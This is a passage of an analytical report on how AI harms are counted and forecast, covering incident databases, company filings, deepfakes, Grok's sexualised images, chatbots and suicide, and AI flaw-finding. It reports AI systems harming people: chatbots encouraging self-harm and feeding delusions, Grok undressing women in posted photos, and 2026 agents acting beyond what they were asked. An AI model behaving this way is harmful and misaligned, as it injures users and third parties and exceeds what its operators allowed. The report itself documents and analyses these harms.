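Databases can also miss a harm because of how they define an incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, took 499 incidents from the AIID and a similar database, both of which define an incident as a single event. They point out that this definition leaves out harms that build up over months or years, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. Similarly, an illustrator who loses commissions to image generators one at a time may lose their living without any single event that an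 editor could enter. MIT's severity scale has the same limitation, and its makers give lost jobs as an example.

Other harms do happen on a particular day, but in private. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in 2025, chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. The AIID had 12 matching entries for that year. Almost all of the conversations had no witness, and the people involved had good reasons not to tell a reporter.

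Which incidents a study includes can reverse its findings. Li and colleagues found that most incidents with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video, harmed people who had not used the system, such as the targets of fake videos. They contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the vast majority of which harmed the user.

### Duplicates and misattributed cases

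Databases can also overcount, and their totals depend on whether one counts entries, separate cases or estimated victims. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for US cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, one separate case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID had fewer duplicates, but some of its entries covered whole groups of victims. Its 12 entries for 2025 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries, one of them about OpenAI's own statement on users who show signs of suicidal thinking.

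What counts as one incident depends heavily on the rule for merging reports. Zhang and colleagues first let their software link reports in chains, so that if A matched B and B matched C, all three became one incident. This produced a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports. When they instead required every report in a group to match every other, the largest group had 151 reports, and 30% of incidents had only one.

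Deciding what role AI played, and whose AI it was, takes judgment too. The Kansas lieutenant used a network of licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife. The AIID counts this as an AI incident, though many people would call it stalking by a police officer with access to a camera network. An entry may name a company because it built the system, ran it, or merely hosted what somebody made with it. A second reviewer independently checked the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla had assigned to companies, and chose a different company for 14. In some cases, such as the bromide poisoning in Seattle, nobody can settle what part the AI played.

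Severity ratings are similarly uncertain. When a report did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Li and colleagues coded the incident as though the decision was wrong, but the report does not establish that.

### What companies tell their investors

Companies know about failures that newspapers never report, so their own disclosures could fill some of the gaps. US-listed companies file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and Chincholikar and Chawla measured how often AI incidents appear in them, using a method they registered in advance. Of the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they could link 307 to a total of 21 US-listed companies. For each of these incidents, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

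Companies specifically disclosed only four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) in their filings. For another three, they disclosed a legal consequence without identifying the incident behind it. For 278 of the remaining 300, the filings contained only general language about AI risk, and that language matched both the technology and the kind of harm in just 84 cases.

Most of the undisclosed incidents went unreported because companies only have to report what is *material*, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and few AI incidents cost a large company enough to qualify. The disclosures that Chincholikar and Chawla found tended to involve financial losses or formal legal action. They include effects of about $304 million at the property website Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car business. Four very large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft) account for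 238 of the 307 incidents. Without the five companies that had the most incidents, the disclosure rate rises to 7.5%, though that is only four cases out of 53. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that they did not test whether any company broke the law. Their sample starts from incidents that had already attracted publicity, so it cannot show how many failures never became known outside a company.

In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of business leaders reported at least one AI incident at their organisation in 2025, the same share as in 2024. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers filings from more than 7,000 companies. If 8% of those had an incident in a given year, that would be about 560 companies, compared with the 21 that Chincholikar and Chawla could match over more than seven years. The comparison is loose because the survey used a different sample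 and a broad definition of an incident, but the gap is very wide.

The share of companies that mention AI risk in their filings rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though these mentions are often generic. This increase is a poor measure of actual failures, because a company can add a paragraph on AI risk without anything having gone wrong.

### Grading an estimate by its evidence

Reporting laws may eventually improve the record, but the existing ones are narrow. In the meantime, Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating whether a harm is becoming more or less common from whatever data exist. The analyst starts with a precise question that states who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and gives each estimate one of four grades:

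| Tier | What the analyst does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the number from an authoritative source | Crashes of driverless cars, which US operators must report |
| 2 | Combines several partial sources | Miles that driverless cars have driven |
| 3 | Asks experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error |
| 4 | Gives no estimate, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree | AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms |

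The weaker of the two grades sets the confidence in the result. Driverless cars are the best-documented of their cases. Recorded crashes nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025, but crashes per mile fell by over 40%. The US road-safety regulator recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the distance driven at about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, by combining an industry association's yearly totals with milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. The rate therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

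The mileage estimate is the weak point because it relies on interpolation and a guess at Waymo's market share, but the conclusion can hold even if the estimate is far off. The crash rate would have stayed level only if the cars had driven about 108 million miles in 2025, and Waymo's milestones imply that it alone drove some 70 million in the second half of the year. Allowing for errors in all four figures, Mengesha and colleagues give a 91% chance that exposure rose while harm per mile fell. Their result covers crashes of any severity, most of which caused only property damage. It does not show whether the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing this would take billions of miles of driving.

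The chatbot estimate is much less reliable. From 2024 to 2025, conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability that chatbots had become safer per conversation, and a 10% probability that they had become less safe. The estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's data, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other company's chatbot. OpenAI had measured how often its models gave undesirable answers in a set of especially challenging conversations, so applying those percentages to all such conversations probably overstates how many had a harmful response. The fall in the share is more believable than the totals, provided that other companies' chatbots improved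 as much as ChatGPT, which nobody outside those companies can check.

For facial recognition, they declined to give a trend. Campaigners had documented ten wrongful arrests up to 2024, but local and state police, who run most of the searches, don't publish how many they run in total. Ten errors would be alarming if police had run a few thousand searches, but might be fewer than human witnesses would make if they had run many millions.

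### How the recorded harms came about

Incident records are better evidence of how AI causes harm than of how often. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, draws on more than 200 AIID cases to distinguish six mechanisms. Three are intentional:

- *Harm by design*: the makers build the system to do something harmful.
- *Misuse*: somebody turns an ordinary system to a harmful purpose. Stanford HAI describes swindlers who used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to convince fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him.
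- *Cyberattacks*: an attacker interferes with the system, for instance by tampering with its instructions.

The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures*: the system gets something wrong. One recent AIID entry concerns an Australian patient whose doctor used AI to transcribe an appointment, and the software added a false claim that she took illegal drugs.
- *Failures of human oversight*: a person who should have caught the error does not, such as a police officer who arrests someone on the strength of a mistaken face match.
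- *Integration harms*: the trouble comes from how people put a system to use, even if it works as intended. A route-planning app that sends heavy traffic down a quiet residential street would be an example.

Making models more reliable would help with AI failures but do little about harm by design or poor oversight. CSET also concludes that a system's capability has so far been only weakly connected to its risk of harm, since many cases involve simple systems built for one purpose. This is a fair warning against regulating only the most powerful models, but it is much weaker evidence that greater capability will not bring greater danger. Simple systems were in use for years before chatbots spread, so they had more time to cause recorded harm, and no incident database can contain harms that require abilities no system has had yet.

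### What developers and researchers expect

Recorded incidents can also show whether experts worry about the harms that actually occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers report, the risks that researchers list and the harms in recorded incidents. The developers' risks come from 461,181 *model cards*, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, collected from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risk, and 52,983 of those just kept the site's blank template. The rest mentioned risks 37,401 times, which left 2,863 different risks after duplicates were removed. The researchers' risks are the 967 in the MIT Risk Repository, which were taken from 43 published frameworks. The harms come from the 869 incidents that the AIID held in January 2025.

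A language model helped to sort all this into seven categories, and its choices for developers' risks agreed with human ones in 84% of a sample of 50. Two categories dominate the developers' statements: bias and toxic content, with 44% of mentions, and technical failures and limitations, with 37%. These are real problems, but they account for only 27% and 24% of incidents. The other five categories compare as follows:

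| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' listed risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud and deliberate disinformation | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance on AI and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

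Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both neglect malicious use and misinformation. Developers also say little about privacy. Social and economic harms take up more than four times as large a share of researchers' attention as they do of incidents. Rao and colleagues regard this emphasis as foresight, because such harms take longer to appear and rarely make the news.

The evidence against developers is stronger than the evidence against researchers. Developers mention malicious use about a fifth as often as it occurs among incidents, and fraud alone makes up 15% of incidents. They may well find it hard to predict what criminals will do with a model, but nobody would learn about the risk of romance scams from a model card that mentions only "realistic faces". For researchers, the figure for malicious use is 17%, compared with 22% among incidents, and bias in news coverage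 could easily produce that gap. Fraud has identifiable victims who go to the police, so it is more likely to be recorded in the AI Incident Database than a slow rise in inequality.

The percentages also measure different things. A researcher's framework lists a risk once, whether its author considers it trivial or catastrophic, while incident databases record more cases where harm is frequent and visible. "AI pursuing its own goals" accounts for less than 1% of both the incidents and the developers' mentions. That shows it was rarely in the news before January 2025, a year before the agent incidents of 2026, but not how likely it is or how much damage it could do.

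## Five warnings about AI compared with what happened

Besides counting incidents, we can check fears about AI by comparing a dated warning with what happened afterward. The five warnings here concern machine-written text, election fakes, sexual images, chatbots and mental health, and software flaws. Most of them combine several claims, some of which proved much more accurate than others.

### OpenAI and GPT-2

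On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing coherently for a page or more. The company published only a small version because, according to its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, or automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). OpenAI did not estimate the probability, date or cost of any of these, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". Later articles, including The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, say OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release", but those words do not appear in the announcement.

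OpenAI released GPT-2 to the public in stages. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) describes a first version 8% of the full model's size, a second about a quarter of its size in May, and a third half its size in August. OpenAI gave selected researchers early access before releasing the full model in November. A team at Cornell University found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the half-size version, so OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model would add little danger. Another team showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

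OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported that by November the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see every threat. The staged release probably did little to prevent misuse, because several outsiders had built their own copies by August and anyone determined to misuse such a model could have found one. Either GPT-2 was not much use to fraudsters and propagandists, or they had not yet noticed it.

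OpenAI's fears about the models after GPT-2 proved more accurate. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people from misusing GPT-3, the next model. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, and was surprised by how many people used GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products or act out racist fantasies. It was also partly wrong about disinformation. It expected long fake articles and limited the length of the model's answers, but this hardly reduced violations, and it came to suspect that short posts were the greater risk.

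Fake news sites did eventually appear. By March 2026, NewsGuard (2026) had identified 3,006 websites that passed off largely machine-written articles as human journalism, more than twice as many as a year earlier. It linked 358 of them to a pro-Russian influence operation. NewsGuard sells this data to advertisers, so it has an incentive to report a large number, though its analysts do check the sites that software flags.

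OpenAI's warning was therefore wrong, or at least several years early, about GPT-2 itself. It was broadly right that cheap machine-written text would attract spammers and propagandists, but it left out some of the other ways they would use it.

### The charge of crying wolf

People who think that safety advocates exaggerate often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls the pattern "scare, hype, release". Three signatories of the 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. In 2026 Anthropic also held back a model it considered dangerous, then released it about two months later. The suspicion that the GPT-2 announcement was a publicity stunt has some basis, because OpenAI gave selected news outlets a demonstration while keeping the full model from most researchers.

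OpenAI later conceded part of the point in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says the company treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected AI to become powerful in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who helped write the 2019 announcement and later led OpenAI's policy research, called this a rewriting of history. He denied that any of the caution depended on a sudden jump, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. He pointed out that OpenAI had released the model gradually and shared lessons at each step, just as it now recommends. He also feared that the company was setting a standard under which nobody could act on a concern without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

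The original announcement supports Brundage's account of the motive. It discusses spam and fake news at length and never mentions a sudden jump in ability. It is also not much like the fable, in which the boy reports a wolf he knows is not there. OpenAI said that harm was possible and that its concern might be mistaken. Delaying a product or calling for a law is a precaution against a possible harm, but critics often treat it as a forecast that the worst will happen. To show that someone cried wolf, they need a specific prediction that failed.

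This defence has limits. A warning without a probability or a date can never be proved wrong, so its author should not get much credit if something similar happens years later. The delay also had drawbacks. Vanya Cohen, who built one of the copies, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on detecting fake text, because such models were the best detectors available. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His view seems about right. The precaution was reasonable and its drawbacks were small, but the publicity around it left many people believing that OpenAI had predicted a disaster.

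### Deepfakes in elections

A *deepfake* is an AI-made image, video or recording that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Before the 2024 elections, the warnings were dramatic. The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual Davos meeting of political and business leaders, called misinformation and disinformation "the most severe short-term risk the world faces". *Don't panic yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, collects other warnings, including a prediction of "tech-enabled Armageddon". It also cites a large survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and false information.

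These warnings included at least four claims: that fakes would be cheap to make and convincing, that there would be many of them, that they would change how people voted, and that people would stop believing genuine evidence. A huge number of people could have been affected, because countries with nearly half the world's population held elections in 2023 and 2024.

The first claim was correct. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1.

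As far as anyone could tell, the predicted wave of AI misinformation did not reach the 2024 elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *Wired* magazine's worldwide list. In 39 of the 78, nobody was trying to deceive. One candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. They estimated that each of the 39 deceptive fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. In the United States, *cheap fakes*, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they had a stake in the result, but other counts were also low. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election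 Results* reports that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI, found 16 viral cases in the 2024 British election and 11 in the European ones.

The third claim, that fakes would sway votes, did worst. Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reports that the Turing researchers found no conclusive evidence that AI-made content had altered the result of any major election. The Alan Turing Institute told the British Parliament that this was because false statements by politicians and influencers greatly outnumbered AI fakes, and because the people who watched the fakes mostly agreed with them already. *Don't panic yet* adds that ordinary campaigning barely moves voters. In one field experiment, about 1.7 million persuadable Americans saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal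 effect.

Precautions may partly explain why AI misinformation did less harm than forecast. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering questions about the US election in its last stages, and the consultant behind the Biden call faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. But the penalties applied only in the United States, and Kapoor and Narayanan knew of no country where AI misinformation had done as much harm as people feared. The preparedness paradox is therefore a weak defense of the election forecasts.

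Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, object to concluding that the fear was wrong. They spent months building a database of AI in American campaigns and found only 71 examples, largely because social media companies no longer give researchers the data they need. Meta and Google label political advertisements that use AI, but the labels are missing from the files researchers can download and search. A list of 71 or 78 cases therefore cannot show how many fakes existed. It also cannot rule out a small effect, such as shifting one voter in a thousand, which could decide a very close race without anyone noticing. The evidence does count strongly against the dramatic forecasts, because they implied effects that people could hardly have missed.

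The supply of AI-made political advertising had grown greatly by the midterm elections of November 2026. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites a count by the Wesleyan Media Project, an American group that tracks political advertising. The group had identified 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America". *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) treats earlier fears as now justified.

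The increase is about 2,700-fold, but from almost nothing, and $137 million is still under 1% of the $15 billion Americans spent on the whole 2024 campaign. The figure also covers all AI advertisements, including honest ones. Chatbot safeguards were patchy. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, in which chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories. However, most could not recognise AI-made images, even their own, and some produced fake election pictures on request.

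All of these figures date from before the vote, so they measure how many fakes campaigns made, not their effect. They show that the predicted flood of fakes came about two years later than forecast, but they do not support the forecast that fakes would decide elections. The last claim, about trust, remains open. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will start to doubt what is real, which would also let politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. Counting fakes cannot test this claim, because the harm would be people disbelieving true things.

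### Sexual images made without consent

Most deepfakes were pornography, although the public debate was about politicians. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder et al., 2019), a report for the security company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without the subject's consent. The victims on the sites it studied were women. The report measured harm that was already happening five years before the 2024 elections.

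Sexual deepfakes received little attention in general forecasts. The survey in which 86% of AI researchers worried about false information covered eleven possible harms, but not sexual images. The GPT-2 announcement mentioned deepfakes only as a reason to be more sceptical of what one sees. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay called sexual images of real people a genuine danger, but excluded them in one sentence because its subject was politics. Specialists were more direct. In August 2025, according to Reuters, a group of campaigners warned xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that its image generator was one small step away from a flood of sexual deepfakes.

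About four months later, in late December 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often complied and posted the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok made over eleven days. From this it estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, or roughly 190 a minute, and that some 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

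The estimate counts pictures of people in swimwear as well as more explicit ones. The group did not check what users had asked for, so the count also includes an unknown number of images of invented people or people who had consented. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

The main precautions came after the harm. On 9 January 2026, X limited the feature to paying customers, and five days later it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok by then. An American law of 2025 required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint, but only from May 2026. Even if a platform removes a picture, others may already have saved it. That X changed the feature so quickly suggests that it could have done so before launch.

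The campaigners correctly predicted the kind of harm, its scale and its timing, which is rare. General forecasters hardly estimated this harm at all, rather than estimating it too low, which was a different mistake from the one they made about elections.

### Suicide and delusion after long chatbot conversations

Early lists of AI risks included self-harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 21 risks by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, described a test in which a chatbot told a fictitious patient to end their life. OpenAI reported that by March 2022 it had built software to detect writing about self-harm. These efforts focused mostly on single bad answers, and much less on what might happen to a lonely or unwell person over months of conversation with a chatbot that kept agreeing with them.

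One psychiatrist, Østergaard (2023), suggested in *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?* that a chatbot that feels like a person, though the user knows it is not one, might feed delusions. He presented this as a hypothesis and gave no figure. Developers gave the idea little thought, and the model cards that Rao and colleagues studied rarely mentioned even the broader risk of relying too much on AI.

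Exposure then grew very fast. By October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. That month, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of them, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that 0.07%, or 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the two groups may overlap. Companies also took some precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and in November, Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, stopped open-ended chats for people under 18.

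The company's figures show how many distressed people use chatbots, but not how many people chatbots have harmed. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in any year, so a service with hundreds of millions of users will have many users with such thoughts. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's users died at that rate, there would be about 72,000 suicides among them every year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of those people would have left long conversations behind. If the chatbot raised that rate by 1%, it would cause 720 deaths a year, an increase that would not be detectable in national statistics.

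Court cases provide much more detail about individual deaths. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died following months of intense conversation with one of its characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle it along with several others. The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They said that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI replied that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both of OpenAI's claims could be true even if the chatbot made things worse. Lawsuits begin with one side's account, and a settlement doesn't determine what caused a death.

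Clinical evidence is only beginning to accumulate. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number could be higher, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, or lower, since some patients may have turned to chatbots because they were already becoming psychotic.

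Experiments can test whether chatbot use harms people or people who are already struggling use chatbots more, but only for milder effects, because no ethical experiment could assign people in crisis to a harmful chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. However, the researchers assigned the kind of conversation, not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as easily as the reverse.

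The early warnings were right that the hazard existed, and the transcripts in these cases make it hard to believe that chatbots never contribute to a death. Developers clearly gave the problem too little attention before 2025. But nobody has yet measured how many deaths chatbots cause, so these cases don't show that anyone underestimated the number.

### Software flaws found by AI

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. The Decoder contrasts this with GPT-2, for which OpenAI had mainly shown samples of text. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In another program, it found a flaw in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without detecting it. In a test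 on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, compared with two from Anthropic's previous model.

The warning was that attackers could use the same skill. Anthropic at first gave the model only to defenders, including eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before others had access. It planned to release models of this strength more widely once it had built safeguards, and did so about two months later. Marcus took the release as proof that the alarm had been hype, noting that the world had not ended and that Anthropic's valuation had risen. The higher valuation is a fair reason for suspicion, but Anthropic had not claimed that the world would end, and the release followed its stated plan. People with nothing to sell had also noticed the change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written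 reports of flaws had gone within a month from obvious rubbish to real problems.

Since then, the number of known security flaws has jumped. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security company, attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

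The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited was 1.4% in both years, but the total number of flaws roughly doubled. That works out to 700 exploited flaws out of about 50,000 in 2025, and 1,400 out of 100,000 in 2026, with six weeks of the year still to go. If AI had mostly found trivial flaws that no attacker would bother with, the share could quite plausibly have fallen to 0.7%, which would have kept the number of exploited flaws at 700. The steady share suggests that the new discoveries are about as useful to attackers as the old ones were. The 2026 share may also rise, because attackers have had little time to work on flaws recorded in October or November.

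Twice as many exploited flaws need not mean twice as much damage. Attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, and neither figure measures the losses. AI did not create most of these flaws. They were already in the software, sometimes for decades, and a defender who finds one first can fix it permanently. But finding flaws helps only if they are then fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Each flaw remains open to any attacker whose own AI finds it until the maintainers write a fix and users install it.

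Anthropic was right about what the model could do, and the rise in exploited flaws fits its concern about attackers. It is unclear whether AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders. Answering that would require figures on losses and on how many attacks the repairs prevented.

### Comparing the five

| Warning | What held up | What failed or remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-written text (2019) | Later models fill thousands of websites with fake journalism | Nobody found significant misuse of GPT-2 itself |
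| Election deepfakes (2024) | Fakes are cheap, and by 2026 campaigns used them widely | No sign that they decided a major election; the effect on trust is unknown |
| Sexual images (2019 and 2025) | Mass production, soon after campaigners warned of it | How many of the Grok images showed people who had not consented |
| Chatbots and mental health (2021 to 2023) | Doctors and families report cases of the kind described | How many of the cases chatbots caused |
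| Software flaws (2026) | Far more known flaws, and about twice as many exploited | How much extra damage resulted |

Four of the five cases are consistent with the idea that people overestimate vivid, public harms and underestimate private, gradual ones. Fake news and election deepfakes, which were vivid and public, did less harm than many people feared. Sexual images and mental illness affect people in private, and forecasters neglected both. The software flaws fit neither group, because the danger is public but hardly vivid to outsiders.

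The cases fit this pattern less closely than they seem to. The Grok episode was sudden, and anyone on X could see it. Deaths linked to chatbots have become a vivid public story, and if chatbots turn out to cause few of them, people may now be overestimating a harm they used to ignore. The errors in the two groups also differ in kind. Forecasters overestimated the effect of election fakes, but they mostly overlooked sexual images and mental illness rather than giving estimates that were too low.

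Another explanation fits about as well. An election fake works only if many people see it, believe it and vote differently because of it. A sexual image harms its subject as soon as one user makes and posts it, and a chatbot can harm a person with nobody else involved. On this view, forecasters went wrong by considering how easily AI could produce something but not how many other people had to respond before it did harm. This would also explain why the GPT-2 warning was more accurate about spam, which is profitable even if very few people fall for it, than about disinformation.

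Five cases are too few to decide between these explanations. The four cases other than the software flaws all fit the first explanation. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, all four would match by chance one time in sixteen. But the warnings about GPT-2 and elections were largely the same warning, so they count as one match. That leaves three matches, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

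The choice of cases makes even that figure too generous. All five are famous, and people chose to write about them knowing roughly how they had turned out. When someone warns of a private harm that never happens, there are no lawsuits or headlines, so the warning rarely gets into a comparison like this one. If there were many such warnings, including them could eliminate the apparent tendency to underestimate private harms.

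A fairer test would start from a complete list made before the results were known, such as the 21 risks that Weidinger and colleagues described in 2021. One group would rate how vivid and how public each harm was, and another, without seeing those ratings, would compare the original concern with what happened. Even then, slow and private harms would be the hardest to score, and many warnings about them would look exaggerated because nobody had measured the harm.

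## Near misses and the AI agent incidents of 2026

Comparing a warning with later events works only if the harm has had time to occur. When disasters are too rare to count, safety engineers study near misses, which are far more common. An airport may go decades without a crash, but its controllers will still see aircraft come too close to each other, and each case shows which safeguard failed and which held. In 2026, AI companies disclosed many events in which *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, did things nobody had asked them to do. A few harmed outsiders, but most apparently did not. Whether these events point to something much worse depends partly on whether small and large accidents have the same causes, which safety researchers have debated for decades.

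### Precursors at nuclear plants

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power and the crew found the fault after about twenty minutes, so the plant suffered no serious damage. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

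The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set up its Accident Sequence Precursor Program in 1979 to catch such warnings. Its analysts review the reports that plants must file on equipment failures and other unplanned events. For each event, they take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, damaging the core. They call the event a *precursor* if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC put the chance of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

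Adding up these chances gives an estimate of how often disasters should happen. If an industry has twenty near misses a year, each with a 1 in 500 chance of ending in serious harm, the expected number of serious events is 20 × 1/500, or 0.04 a year (one every 25 years). This estimate is much more informative than the absence of disasters. After ten years without a serious event, the rule of three shows only that the rate is probably below 0.3 a year. In that time, the industry would have had about 200 near misses, enough to measure how often they occur to within about 14%.

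The 1 in 500 figure is the weak point because it comes from a model rather than a count. If the true figure is 1 in 50, the industry should expect 0.4 serious events a year, and if it is 1 in 5,000, only 0.004. The ten years without a serious event are evidence against 1 in 50, since such a run would have had only a 2% chance at that rate. They barely help distinguish 1 in 500 from 1 in 5,000, because the chance of such a run is 67% at the first rate and 96% at the second.

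An early estimate of this kind from the NRC's own programme was much higher than the later accident rate. Minarick and Kukielka, whose 1982 study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory was the programme's first large one, found 169 precursors between 1969 and 1979 and used them to estimate between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, American reactors should have had at least seven more such accidents since then, but they have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another. The nuclear industry said at the time that the estimate was much too high, and it may have been right. But the NRC also made plants change their equipment and retrain their operators after Three Mile Island, so plants in later decades differed from those in the study.

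### Whether small accidents predict large ones

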